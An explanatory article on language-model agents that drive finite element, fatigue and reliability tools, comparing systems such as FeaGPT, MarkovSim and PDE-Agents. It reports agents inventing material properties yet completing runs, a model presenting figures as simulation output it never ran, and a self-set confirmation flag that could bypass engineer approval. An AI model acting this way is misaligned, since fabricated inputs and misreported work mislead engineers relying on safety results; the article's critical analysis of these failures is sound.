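# How reliably language models run engineering analysis tools

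## Engineering analysis tools and how a language model drives them

Engineers use numerical analysis programs to calculate how far a part or structure will bend, what stress its material will carry, how many load cycles it will last and how likely it is to fail. One program seldom covers all of this, so engineers usually use a toolchain, a sequence of specialised programs in which each uses the output of the one before. Until recently, a trained analyst prepared every input, started every run and transferred results between programs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now do much of this from a request in plain words. This work, called orchestration, consists of deciding which tools to run, in what order and with what inputs, and passing results between them. Systems differ in how much of it they leave to the model. With any of them, someone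 may rely on an incorrect result because it can look as plausible as a correct one.

### What the programs take in and give out

A finite element code calculates how a solid body deforms under load. It divides the body into small pieces called elements, which together form the mesh, and solves the equations of force balance for all of them at once. The analyst supplies the shape, the mesh, the material's stiffness, the loads and the supports. The code returns the displacement of every point in the mesh and the stress in every element. Stress is force per unit area, usually measured in megapascals (MPa).

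*FeaGPT* (Qi, Xu and Chu, 2025) includes an example of the structured file that a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, fills in for such a run. The file specifies an aluminium alloy with a stiffness of 71.7 GPa, a force of 500 N on the right edge, a left edge that cannot move in any direction, and a fine mesh with extra refinement around a hole. The system then matches phrases like "right edge" to surfaces of the part and passes the job to CalculiX, an open-source solver. If it matched a phrase to the wrong surface, the equations would usually still have a solution. Even a model wing only 200 mm long needed a mesh of roughly 129,000 elements. For a turbocharger compressor wheel at 110,000 revolutions per minute, the analysis gave a peak stress of 432 MPa at the blade roots and a movement of 0.37 mm at the blade tips, which are the figures an engineer would look at first.

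A part that survives a load once can still break under a smaller load that is repeated. Fatigue codes predict this kind of failure from the stress history at the critical spot and an S–N curve, which gives the number of cycles to failure, N, at each stress level, S. They output a life in cycles or a damage figure. The curve depends on the material and, as *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (2025) explains, on how much a hole, fillet or notch raises the local stress.

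Service loads are irregular, so a fatigue code first sorts the load history into separate cycles, a procedure called rainflow counting. It then adds up the damage by Miner's rule. If the life at some stress is N cycles, then n cycles at that stress use up n/N of the part's life, and the rule predicts failure when the sum over all stress levels reaches 1. The rule treats the damage from each cycle as independent of the rest, so a heavy load counts the same whether it comes early or late. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026) follows this sequence but also extends the S–N curve below the usual endurance limit, so that small cycles do some damage too.

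Someone also has to choose the fatigue curve. ABS's *Guide for Fatigue Assessment of Offshore Structures* (2020) has separate curves for the same broad family of structural details in air, in seawater with cathodic protection (an electrical defence against corrosion) and in seawater with free corrosion. The stress from a finite element code may need converting before it can be used with the curve. Qi and colleagues calculated fatigue from stress for 432 variants of their wing, using half the peak stress as the amplitude their curve required. Only 40 variants stayed below the alloy's fatigue limit of 160 MPa, and even fewer would have done so without the halving.

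Both calculations give one answer for one set of inputs, but loads, dimensions and material strength vary. Structural reliability programs account for this variation. Their inputs are a set of random variables, each with a probability distribution, and a limit-state function g, which is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. The boundary g = 0 is the limit state. The outputs are the failure probability P and the reliability index β, which restates P on the scale of the normal distribution. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher β means a safer structure. β = 2 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 44, β = 3 to about 1 in 740 and β = 4 to about 1 in 32,000.

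Two very common ways to compute P are Monte Carlo simulation and the first-order reliability method (FORM). Monte Carlo simulation draws many random cases and counts the failures. It makes no assumption about the shape of the limit state, but it is slow when failure is rare. Jeon and colleagues used about 150,000 draws to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 250 to within roughly 4%, and 82 million draws for one of 6 in a million. That many draws is practical when each one evaluates a formula, but not when each one requires a finite element run. FORM searches for the most probable failure point and replaces the limit state with a flat surface there. It is fast, but biased when the real surface is strongly curved.

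In practice, fatigue analysis and structural reliability analysis should be done together, because measured fatigue lives vary widely. *Fatigue life prediction and reliability analysis*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, reviews how to go from a single predicted life to a probability, and describes both analyses as crucial to the long-term safety of major equipment in service.

### The loop by which a model runs them

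A language model without tools can write text that looks like a computed result. Jeon and colleagues gave 20 structural reliability problems to Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, once each and with no tools. The median error in the failure probability was 76.6%, compared with 3.8% when models of the same family wrote code and a conventional solver ran it. In one direct answer, the model presented its figures as the output of a simulation, which it had no means of running. The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning mode, and a stronger model would probably do better. Still, the usual approach now is to leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program.

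The standard way to join the two is an agent. Han, Uzuoka and Ueda (2026), in *Connecting AI Agents to Live Discrete Element Simulations*, use the word for a program that runs a language model in a loop, with a goal and a set of tools. One pass goes like this:

1. The model reads the request, along with descriptions of the tools it may use.
2. It plans which analysis to run and in what steps.
3. It writes a tool call with the inputs filled in, or a script.
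4. The program around the model, the harness, runs the call and returns the output or an error message. The harness also sets what the model sees, which tools it may call, when checks run and when the model stops.
5. The model reads what came back, and then makes the next call, repairs the last one or reports a result.

A GPT-5 agent in *From Data to Theory* (2026) followed this pattern when asked to fit a standard law of fatigue crack growth to measurements. It had ten tools, including ones to load data, fit the model and validate the fit. In its first log entry, the agent notes that it must load the data before doing anything else, and it calls the loading tool. Planning can also mean splitting a request into steps. When asked for the fatigue damage that traffic does to a structure, the system in *SHM-Agents* (2026) first generates half an hour of vehicle loads and then passes them to a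 fatigue calculation.

Han and colleagues describe an agent that corrected its own wrong guesses at a command. The agent works with an engine that simulates sand and other granular material, and it needed to set the velocity of one particle. It first tried "ball velocity". No such command exists, and the documentation tool returned the names of the twenty that do. The agent then tried "ball property", found that this concerned something else, and got to the right command, "ball attribute", on the third call. The agent could correct itself because every wrong guess produced a response that revealed the mistake, which doesn't happen when a wrong input produces a normal-looking answer.

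Some systems keep the steps in a fixed order and do not let the model go back on its own. Jeon and colleagues built one and demonstrate it with a request about a slender steel column. The user gives a mean and a spread for the column's stiffness, cross-section, length and load, and defines failure as the load exceeding the buckling capacity. One language model turns this description into four random variables and a limit-state function. A second recommends a FORM-type method and waits for the user to agree. A third writes a short Python script that calls a ready-made solver. An ordinary program with no language model runs the script and reads the last two lines of output, which give β = 2.663 and a failure probability of about 1 in 258. A final model writes up the result and includes a comparison showing that β is below 3.8, the European design code's reference value for an ultimate limit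 state.

The column calculation also depends on a unit conversion. The stiffness is in MPa and the load in kilonewtons, so the formula needs a factor of 1,000, which the user had already included. Without it, the calculated buckling capacity of the average column would drop from about 1,830 kN to 1.83 kN.

### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

The model is normally given a tool's declaration but not its code. The declaration contains the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and a list of parameters with a description of each. The model has only that text to decide whether the tool suits the job and what to enter. If the description of a fatigue tool doesn't specify whether it takes stress amplitude or peak stress, the model has to guess.

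Each vendor of language models used to have its own format for such declarations, so a tool written for one had to be rewritten for the next. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, removes that work. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, according to *Seismology modeling agent* (2025). Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, which uses one plug for many devices. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the fifth release of the specification and put downloads of the developer kits at more than 400 million a month.

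The standard has three roles: host, client and server. *Agentic AI for Staged Three-Dimensional Finite-Element Tunnel Modelling* (Duangsano, Chao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with PLAXIS 3D, a finite element package for soil and tunnels. The host is the application in which the user talks to the model. A client inside the host keeps a connection to one server, which offers the tools and translates each call into PLAXIS commands. The client mainly sends two kinds of request, one for the server's list of tools and one to call a tool by name with its inputs. The same server can therefore work with models from different vendors, and Duangsano and colleagues drove theirs from both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

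Whoever writes the server decides how finely to divide a program into tools. The PLAXIS server has 19 tools. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) exposes a materials simulation code through ten, and Han and colleagues mention a server with 76 for the multiphysics package COMSOL. Their own granular engine has thousands of commands, and declaring each one as a tool would fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so they settled on seven. Two search and browse the manual, and the other five run code and manage long simulations. Finding the velocity command by keyword took about 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 241,000 for the whole manual.

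The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all inputs. It recommends returning errors, such as an out-of-range value, to the language model so that it can correct them and retry, and it also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. Validation catches only the errors that the server's author has written rules for. In an early version of the PLAXIS server, a call that left out the size of the soil block got a default of 10 by 10 metres, and the resulting soil models looked correct but were meaningless. Duangsano and colleagues made the dimensions compulsory. They also made the server reject any input name it does not recognise, because a language model that invented a name would otherwise proceed as if it had set a value.

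No such rule can tell that a perfectly valid number is the wrong one.

### One chain, worked through

Suppose a load on a steel bracket swings between zero and 50 kN, and the owner wants to know how likely the bracket is to fail within 500,000 cycles (all figures here are invented). The finite element code returns a stress of 100 MPa at the most stressed point. The fatigue code calculates the life in cycles from the curve N = C/S³, where C = 2×10¹² and S is the stress in MPa. This gives 2×10¹²/10⁶, or 2 million cycles. By Miner's rule, the planned 500,000 cycles use up a quarter of that life.

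Now let the life scatter. Suppose that ln N, the natural logarithm of the life, follows a normal distribution around ln(2,000,000) with a standard deviation of 0.6. The bracket fails if its life is no longer than the number of cycles applied, n, so the limit-state function is g = ln N − ln n. The reliability index is the distance from the average case to the limit state, counted in standard deviations:

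β = (ln 2,000,000 − ln 500,000) / 0.6 = ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.31

The failure probability is then about 1 in 100. FORM is exact here because it approximates g as linear, and g is already a linear function of a single normal variable. A Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 draws would produce around 104 failures.

If the model instead enters the load as 40 kN, a linear calculation reduces the stress in proportion to the load, giving 80 MPa, and every result calculated from that stress also changes.

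| Invented example | Load entered correctly | Load entered as 40 kN |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 100 MPa | 80 MPa |
| Life | 2.0 million cycles | 3.9 million cycles |
| Share of life used | 25% | 13% |
| β | 2.31 | 3.43 |
| Failure probability | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 3,300 |

An error of a fifth in the stress changed the failure probability by a factor of about 34. The S–N curve cubes the stress, so the error nearly doubled the calculated life, and in the thin tail of the normal distribution that shift changed the probability much more. An owner who tolerates a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would accept a bracket that the correct figures would have led them to reject.

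Nothing in the output shows the mistake. All three programs finish, the stress is ordinary for steel, and the life, the damage and β are consistent with each other. A second run with Monte Carlo simulation in place of FORM would confirm the wrong answer, since both start from the same 80 MPa. The only ways to find the mistake are to compare the load in the request with the load in the input file or to work out the stress independently.

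### Planning errors, tool-use errors, and whether anyone can see them

Entering the wrong load is a tool-use error, because the model called a suitable tool with a wrong or malformed input. A planning error comes earlier, when the model chooses the wrong analysis or method, leaves out a step or puts the steps in the wrong order. With the bracket, a model might stop after the finite element run, compare 100 MPa with an invented yield strength of 250 MPa, and report a safety factor of 2.5. The arithmetic is right, but the result covers only a single load, and the owner asked about half a million loads.

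The line between inputs and methods is not always sharp. An S–N curve is formally an input, but choosing one takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a method. If the bracket stood unprotected in seawater and the correct constant were 1×10¹², the true β would be ln 2/0.6, or 1.16, and the failure probability would be about 1 in 8, but a model that kept the curve for air would still report 1 in 100.

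Both kinds of mistake can be loud or silent. A loud error stops the run or produces a message. If the model makes the planning error of calling the structural reliability code before it has a fatigue life to supply, the missing input will stop the run. If it sends the stress as the text "100 MPa" where the tool expects a bare number, a strict server will reject the call, and the model can correct it within the loop. With a silent error, the run finishes and returns a plausible but wrong result, as with the 40 kN load. Some mistakes fall in between. A column capacity of 1.83 kN triggers no message, but anyone who checks the number can tell from its size that something is wrong.

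Both kinds of silent error occur in real systems. For a bridge girder with a strongly curved limit state, the system that Jeon and colleagues built chose FORM and returned β = 3.03, a failure probability of roughly 1 in 800. Monte Carlo simulation gave β = 2.00, or about 1 in 40. This was a planning error because the discrepancy came from the choice of method, not the inputs. The software offers a more accurate method after a first FORM run, but uses it only if the user accepts.

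Duangsano and colleagues found a similar hard-to-notice tool-use error. One of their 12 tunnel problems includes a load of 20 kN/m² on the ground surface. Of the 111 automatically built models that they could compare with a reference, four, all for this problem, left the load out. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 each produced one. The shared building script used a default in place of the missing input, so the model looked well formed. When the faulty model was solved, it predicted a maximum settlement of 9.48 mm instead of 10.06 mm, a difference that few engineers would spot by eye.

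Cases like these are why two measures of success should be kept separate. The execution rate is the share of tasks in which the programs run to the end, whatever the result. The acceptance rate is the share in which the result also meets the numerical and physical criteria set for it. The bracket at 80 MPa would count towards the execution rate, and probably towards the acceptance rate too, unless one of the criteria checked the load.

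## Three views on how much the language model should do alone

Builders of these systems disagree about how to guard against mistakes like the wrong load on the bracket. Some let the language model run the whole analysis and expect it to find and fix most of its own errors. Others have it only read the request and leave all the numerical work to code that people have written and tested. A more cautious group lets nothing run until an engineer has approved the inputs. Few systems fit one view perfectly, but the reasons and evidence for each view differ.

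### The agent runs the whole analysis

The first argument for full delegation is that it saves engineers time. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes expert attention as a central bottleneck in simulation work. Even a simple finite element task takes dozens of operations in the software, and nobody knows beforehand how much trial and error it will need. Qi and colleagues also want to open the work to people without the training, by replacing hundreds of manual steps with one request in plain words. An agent that writes its own inputs can attempt an analysis that nobody has prepared for. Lei and colleagues expect their system to improve whenever a better language model comes out, because most of the system's skill comes from the model.

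FeaGPT, the system that Qi and colleagues built, goes from text to a finished report in five stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro fills in the structured file described earlier. It takes missing values from a store of material data and past analyses, so the words "aerospace aluminum" are enough to select a particular alloy and its properties.
2. The system creates the shape in FreeCAD, an open-source design program. If the part closely resembles one in the store, it reuses the stored definition with new dimensions. If not, Gemini writes a new FreeCAD script, and ordinary code checks the script for syntax errors, forbidden commands and impossible geometry.
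3. Gmsh, an open-source mesh generator, divides the shape into elements, with smaller ones near holes and joints.
4. The system translates the file into CalculiX input, runs the solver and extracts the stresses and displacements.
5. If the request covers many designs, an analysis module compares them. The wording decides the method. "Find the optimal design", for example, starts a search for the best compromises between competing aims.

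In the main demonstration, the wing study mentioned earlier, the request gave ranges for the thickness of the shell and ribs, the width of the spars, and the number of spars and ribs, for a total of 3 × 6 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 432 designs. CalculiX converged on all of them in about seven hours on one workstation, and the system picked 11 designs with the best trade-offs between weight and stress. Two other requests, for turbocharger rotors, also produced input files that ran without manual correction.

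These results are weaker evidence about the language model than one might expect from the number 432, because Gemini had to interpret only one request for the wing. Gemini also wrote none of the shapes, since the system recognised the wing profile and built every variant from a stored definition. Qi and colleagues judged success by convergence, valid meshes and results in a plausible range, and they report no comparison of the stresses with a reference solution. One of the 11 selected designs has a peak stress of 583 MPa, although the alloy yields at 503 MPa. They call this design acceptable for an expendable drone, but its metal would start to deform permanently before the wing reached its highest load.

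In *AutoFEA*, Hou, Johnson and colleagues delegate a little less to the language model. It also writes CalculiX input, but they take the shape and mesh as given because both are hard to describe in words. They prepared 512 example projects. For a new request, the system finds the most similar example and uses its list of steps as a pattern for the new plan. It then retrieves working code for each step, taking the earlier steps into account. The language model adapts and joins the code, then compares the result with the request before the solver runs. Hou and colleagues put this material in the prompt, a technique known as grounding, because a language model without it tends to write plausible but incorrect input.

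*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026), from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, reports a much longer record of runs. Of 1,369 heat-transfer simulations up to April 2026, 1,339 (97.8%) succeeded. A supervising language model passes each request to one of three agents. The agent that runs simulations can take up to 25 steps and has nine tools, including ones that check a set of inputs, run the solver and debug a failed run. The agents use open-weight models, currently Qwen3-Coder-Next and Llama 4 Scout by default.

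In Adhikari and colleagues' study, retries raised the agent's success rate from 85.4% to 95.7% of 421 tasks. The additional 10.3% succeeded after the agent ran the solver again or debugged, usually to correct a boundary condition or an unstable time step. The remaining 4.3% failed once, and the agent never tried again. Adhikari and colleagues credit retries with a larger rise, from 85.4% to 97.8%, but the 97.8% is a share of 1,369 runs, and one task can include many runs. The runs are also less varied than one would expect from their number, since 805 of them came from a script that stepped through parameter values in eight prepared studies.

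The 97.8% success rate counts simulations that completed, whether or not their results were correct. In a separate experiment with 50 tasks, Adhikari and colleagues show that a simulation can complete and still give a wrong answer. Ten of the tasks named fictional materials whose properties existed only in the system's own database. Without access to the database, the agent still completed all 50 tasks by making up the missing properties. For a material called Pyrathane, it chose thermal conductivities between 0.15 and 0.35 W/m·K, when the database value was 312. In one time-dependent problem, this gave a peak temperature of 2,949 K instead of 2,000 K.

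The invented numbers don't always change the result, so a correct result doesn't prove that the inputs were correct. Adhikari and colleagues reran seven problems with the true and the invented properties, and in three of them the temperatures came out the same. Those three had fixed temperatures at the boundaries and had reached a steady state, so conductivity didn't affect the answer.

The agent did better when similar past runs and material data were retrieved and placed in its prompt before it started. It then used the right properties on all ten tasks and again completed all 50, the same 100% execution rate as when it used invented properties. Making the agent consult the database before every run worked less well. It completed 47 of the 50 tasks, and two of the three failures occurred because it used up its steps on lookups and never started the solver.

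Lei and colleagues set a harder test, with published reference values to meet. Their harness, MarkovSim, uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to run the commercial finite element package Abaqus. One agent settles the problem specification, another writes a plan, and a third builds the analysis one step at a time. The plan gives each step's objective, the operations needed and how to check them. For each step, the third agent writes a script and runs it on a temporary copy of the analysis. It then looks for error messages and checks the physics, for example by reading back the number of elements or inspecting a picture of the loads. The change becomes permanent only if both checks pass.

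A MarkovSim run makes about 500 to 1,150 calls to the language model, and a record of them all would not fit in the model's context window. It therefore writes everything to files and regularly clears the context. The agent starts each new phase with about 11,000 tokens, which contain its instructions, the current step and an inventory of what it has built so far.

Lei and colleagues ran six benchmark problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference value. In one of the two failures, a unit mismatch between steps became apparent only when the agent tried to extract the results, and its attempted repair made the analysis unusable. In the other, the agent reported a stress of almost exactly the right size but with the wrong sign, which swaps tension and compression, and the error passed every check.

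MarkovSim is designed to consult an engineer. In the tests, a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.8, played that role without seeing the reference values. It reviewed the agent's work 134 times and asked for a correction 27 times. All 27 corrections concerned the engineering, such as the direction of a load, not the use of Abaqus. A buckling problem needed three or four corrections in every run. The agent achieved the result of 16 out of 18 with this help, and would probably have done worse alone.

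A tolerance of 10% is also loose if the stress will be used in a fatigue code. For the invented bracket from earlier, a stress of 90 MPa instead of 100 MPa would just pass this test but change the failure probability from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 440.

### The language model reads the request and human-written code computes

Upadhyay and Reinhart (2026), in *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS*, argue that a language model should never write solver code, because the code becomes part of the numerical method and a wrong equation or boundary condition directly affects the result. They cite a benchmark on COMSOL in which the best agent wrote executable commands 88% of the time but fully solved none of the problems. Other developers respond to such failures with extra training, more agents or more rounds of repair, while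 Upadhyay and Reinhart remove the language model from that part of the system. People can then test the solver code once against known answers, and it will behave the same way for every user.

Their system, published in June 2026, uses FEniCS, an open-source library for solving the equations of physics by finite elements. A request goes through it as follows:

1. A language model fills in a fixed form with the type of problem, the shape, the material, the supports, the loads and the outputs wanted.
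2. Ordinary code validates the form. It checks, for example, that the stiffness is positive and that the supports stop the body from drifting freely. If a check fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again, up to three times.
3. For common shapes such as boxes, cylinders and plates with holes, human-written code generates the geometry. For anything else the language model writes a Gmsh script, which must pass its own checks.
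4. Ordinary code creates the mesh.
5. A dispatcher reads the type of problem from the form and selects one of five solver templates. They cover linear elasticity, rubber-like materials, permanent deformation of metals, stress caused by heat, and fracture.
6. The template inserts the values from the form into a complete FEniCS script, which the system runs. If the solver fails to converge, fixed rules refine the mesh or reduce the load step, without involving the language model.
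7. A final program extracts the results.

The dispatch in step 5 is deterministic, so the same form always leads to the same template and script. The language model still makes the planning decision by filling in the problem type, but it has only five options.

Upadhyay and Reinhart tested the two halves of the system separately. On ten benchmark cases, the templates came within 1% of the reference for the simpler physics and within about 5% for permanent deformation and fracture. To test how well requests were read, they gave 15 prompts to an off-the-shelf language model that they do not name. Nine of the 15 forms were valid at the first attempt, and all 15 were after retries. On the ten prompts that described a clear, solvable problem, the language model chose the right type every time and filled in 97.1% of the fields correctly. Its only mistake was leaving temperature out of the requested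 outputs. It also wrote usable geometry for nine of ten unusual shapes, but failed three times on the tenth, a plate with a round-ended slot.

These are good scores on very few cases. A language model that chose the wrong type of problem one time in four would still get ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

The 15 valid forms out of 15 are also less reassuring than they look, because some of the prompts had no valid reading. One was just the word "Beam." Another asked for a hole of 60 mm radius in a plate 100 mm wide, a third specified rubber with a negative stiffness, and a fourth described a steel cube with no supports or loads. The system turned all of them into valid forms by supplying or changing values itself. Upadhyay and Reinhart acknowledge that their test measures whether the system repairs bad prompts, not whether it refuses them. In a different trial, the system rejected a request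 for a bracket that left out the material and most of the supports, so a user can't easily predict whether it will repair a request or reject it.

So the risk now lies in the values entered in the form rather than in the code. The validator would accept a load of 40 kN on the bracket as readily as one of 50 kN. The made-up conductivities that Adhikari and colleagues found also went into a fixed heat solver, which they had checked against exact solutions. But they point out that this arrangement has an advantage, because when people have already verified the solver, anyone can compare the inputs with the correct values one by one. When the language model also writes the code, a wrong result could come from the inputs, the code or both.

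Checks on the form do not cover the answer either. To demonstrate the whole system, Upadhyay and Reinhart asked for an analysis of a steel L-shaped bracket with arms 80 mm long. The run took 87.5 seconds and gave a maximum displacement of 50.8 mm, more than half the length of an arm. Most engineers would question that result, but the system had no rule that would have flagged it. Upadhyay and Reinhart present the case as a demonstration of the workflow and not as an assessment of the bracket.

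The approach's main drawback is that the system can't do any physics outside its templates. Someone has to write and review a new template for each new type of problem. The existing five do not handle contact between parts, which many engineering problems involve. They also don't cover fatigue or structural reliability, so the bracket owner who wanted a failure probability would get a stress and have to find the probability another way. Upadhyay and Reinhart accept this limitation and say that their system is "not an autonomous mechanics agent".

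### An engineer approves each decision

Another response to errors in the form is to have a person read it before anything runs. Yarmohamadi argues for this in *Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Visualization for LLM-Assisted Structural Simulations*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino. People who only watch an automated process gradually lose track of it, and then lack the background to step in when something goes wrong. Default values are a particular danger because an engineer may believe that a run used the material they chose when it used the program's default. Yarmohamadi therefore wants every input to reflect a decision the engineer made. The reliability system built by Jeon and colleagues applies the same idea to a planning decision by waiting for the user to agree to a method. Human review also suits a profession in which a named person has to answer for the calculation.

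Yarmohamadi's framework connects GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to Code_Aster, an open-source finite element program. It handles beams resting on a support at each end with a load in the middle, and beams fixed at one end with a load at the tip. A basic analysis needs eight values: the beam's length, the number of elements, three material properties, the height and width of the cross-section, and the load.

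The language model takes the input values it can find in the engineer's first message and prompts the engineer for the rest. It may use default values only if the engineer tells it to. An engineer who doesn't know a value can ask for it, and the system looks it up in a catalogue of standard materials and sections, shows the source and waits for the engineer to accept, change or reject the value. Ordinary code converts each value to the right type. The language model then lists all the inputs with their units and requests permission to run the analysis.

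After approval, a fixed sequence of programs creates the geometry, mesh and input files and starts Code_Aster. If any program fails to produce its file, the sequence stops. The system can then compare the result of a completed run with a hand formula and with OpenSees, a separate structural analysis program. Like Upadhyay and Reinhart, Yarmohamadi keeps the language model out of all numerical work.

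The prompt instructs the language model to ask the engineer for permission before starting an analysis, and the function that starts it rejects any call without a confirmation flag. Yarmohamadi presents the flag as a guarantee that holds whatever the model attempts. But the model appears to set the flag itself once the engineer has said yes. If so, it could start an analysis without permission by setting the flag. A button that only the engineer could press would be a stronger barrier.

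Yarmohamadi tested the framework in five scripted conversations:

- A complete request ran after one confirmation.
- A request without a cross-section led the system to offer sections from its catalogue and wait for a choice.
- A request with numbers but no units led it to ask which units the engineer meant.
- A request for a beam fixed at both ends, which the framework does not support, led it to refuse.
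- A series of three runs with a changed load and then a changed section required a new confirmation each time.

The first three conversations described the same beam and gave the same deflection of 7.23 mm, which agrees with the hand formula. None of the five conversations tested the command to stop. Yarmohamadi designed the system, wrote the scripts and played the engineer, and acknowledges the risk of bias. The tests show that the approval step works with a cooperative user on a simple beam, but they do not measure whether an engineer would notice one wrong number in a list.

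The thesis contains such a number. In the first conversation, the engineer's request gives the load as 1,500 N, but a deflection of 7.23 mm corresponds to 15,000 N. At 1,500 N the beam would bend by 0.72 mm. The error is probably in the write-up, since the load is 15 kN in the next two conversations. The system's own report described excellent agreement between Code_Aster, OpenSees and the hand formula. As with the bracket, this agreement doesn't check the load, because all three calculations used the same one.

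Approval also takes time. The three conversations about this beam took six to eight messages each, although an engineer can solve the problem with one formula. A realistic analysis has many more inputs. Yarmohamadi recognises that too many approval requests add mental effort without much benefit, and that people may start approving them without thinking.

### Where the views part

The systems differ in who makes the decisions around the solver.

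| System | Who chooses the analysis | Who writes what the solver runs | Who approves before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeaGPT, by Qi and colleagues | Language model | Language model, with stored patterns | No one |
| AutoFEA, by Hou and colleagues | Language model | Language model, from retrieved examples | No one |
| MarkovSim, by Lei and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Engineer (a second language model in the tests) |
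| PDE-Agents, by Adhikari and colleagues | Fixed in advance (heat transfer) | People | No one |
| FEniCS interface, by Upadhyay and Reinhart | Language model, from five types | People, except for unusual shapes | No one |
| Code_Aster framework, by Yarmohamadi | Fixed in advance (two kinds of beam) | People | Engineer |

The success rates don't show which arrangement is best, because "success" can mean a completed run, a valid form or a stress within 10% of a reference. The disagreement is about a few questions that evidence can answer.

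How much a language model should do alone depends partly on how well it plans. If it rarely chooses the wrong analysis, limiting it to five templates or two kinds of beam rules out a lot of useful work and prevents few errors. The answer also depends on whether the model uses the tools correctly once it has chosen them. Human-written solver code removes one source of error, but the model still has to interpret the request to get the loads, units and material properties.

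How much the model should do alone also depends heavily on whether its errors are easy to detect. In PDE-Agents, retries helped when a run stopped, but they did not correct an invented conductivity in a run that finished. The case for full delegation is strong if most errors are easy to detect and much weaker if many are not.

Including material data in the prompt stopped the model from inventing properties, and MarkovSim's checks caught most faults before the agent built on them. Supporters of this view can argue that better prompts and self-checks will remove the silent errors too, but both MarkovSim's checks and the reviewing model missed the wrong sign on the stress.

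The last question is whether people catch the remaining errors. Yarmohamadi's framework depends on this more than the others do, but neither it nor MarkovSim has yet been tested to see whether an independent engineer would notice a wrong input.

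## Choosing the right analysis and the right order of steps

Most tests of these systems give one score for the whole job, which doesn't show whether a failure came from a bad plan or a wrong input. Two 2026 papers test planning separately. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a language model picks a suitable method for a structural reliability problem. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find the right tools for judging machine health and use them in the right order. Neither paper tested the strongest current models, and results on newer models so far come mostly from other kinds of work.

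### Picking a method before the answer is known

The choice between FORM and Monte Carlo simulation depends on how curved the limit state is and how rare failure is. An analyst with only the problem statement has to guess at both, because the analysis is supposed to determine them.

The system that Jeon and colleagues published in July 2026 makes this choice partway through a fixed sequence. An agent called the Orchestrator first sorts each message into one of five kinds, such as a new problem, a change to an existing one or a request to explain a result. Four other language-model agents and an ordinary program, the Runner, carry out the main steps shown in the earlier column example, from extracting the variables to explaining the result. One of these agents, the Method Planner, picks one of three categories of method.

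Because the order of steps is fixed, a poor choice of method reaches the final report unless the user intervenes. The system pauses up to four times for the user to supply missing information, confirm or change the category, choose an advanced method if that category was selected, and accept or decline one refinement after a FORM run.

The FORM category contains FORM itself and two refinements of it. The Monte Carlo category is plain random sampling. The advanced category covers sampling techniques for rare failures, such as subset simulation, which reaches a very rare event through a series of less rare ones. To decide which category was correct for a problem, Jeon and colleagues solved it beforehand with all their solvers and applied a rule:

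- If β is above 3.5, a failure probability below about 1 in 4,300, the correct category is advanced.
- If β is 3.5 or lower and FORM comes within 5% of the Monte Carlo β, the correct category is FORM.
- If β is 3.5 or lower and FORM misses by more than 5%, the correct category is Monte Carlo.

The test set has 20 problems written for the study, each with 2 to 30 random variables. The rule assigns 8 to FORM, 6 to Monte Carlo and 6 to the advanced category. Three versions of the planner had to name each problem's category from its specification alone. All three used Gemma 4 and had the rule in their prompt.

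| Planner | FORM problems correct | Monte Carlo problems correct | Advanced problems correct | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, untuned | 8 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Gemma 4 26B, untuned | 8 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B, fine-tuned | 7 of 8 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The untuned models chose FORM for most of the problems. The smaller model scored 40%, the same as a program that always answered "FORM", so its score is no evidence that it could tell the problems apart. A bias toward FORM is also worse than a bias toward Monte Carlo simulation, because FORM can return a wrong probability without warning on a strongly curved problem, while Monte Carlo on an easy problem just wastes some computing time.

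Fine-tuning improved the small model's score on these problems, but with only 20 problems, the gain could be luck. Jeon and colleagues trained the model on 150 made-up problems that they had labelled with the same rule. It then got six problems right that the untuned version had got wrong, and one wrong that the untuned version had got right. A standard test for paired results gives p = 0.125 against the untuned small model and p = 0.375 against the larger one, neither close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Rerunning the problems with some randomness in the model's output hardly changed the scores, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of problems.

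The models were also small, and the prompt instructed them to return the category without reasoning. This makes it hard to judge curvature in a space of up to 30 dimensions, where an engineer would probably sketch the problem or try a quick calculation first. Jeon and colleagues did not test any frontier models and say that such a comparison is still needed. I would therefore treat the 40% to 65% as a warning about small models that must answer without reasoning, not as an estimate for current frontier models.

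### What the wrong method does to the result

In a separate test, Jeon and colleagues ran the whole system with the fine-tuned planner on the same 20 problems. All 20 runs finished and returned a β. The median error in the failure probability was 3.8%, but the error exceeded 20% on five problems and 50% on two.

The worst case was the bridge girder mentioned earlier, for which the planner chose FORM. The failure probabilities follow from the two values of β:

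P (FORM) = Φ(−3.032) ≈ 0.0012

P (Monte Carlo) = Φ(−1.998) ≈ 0.0229

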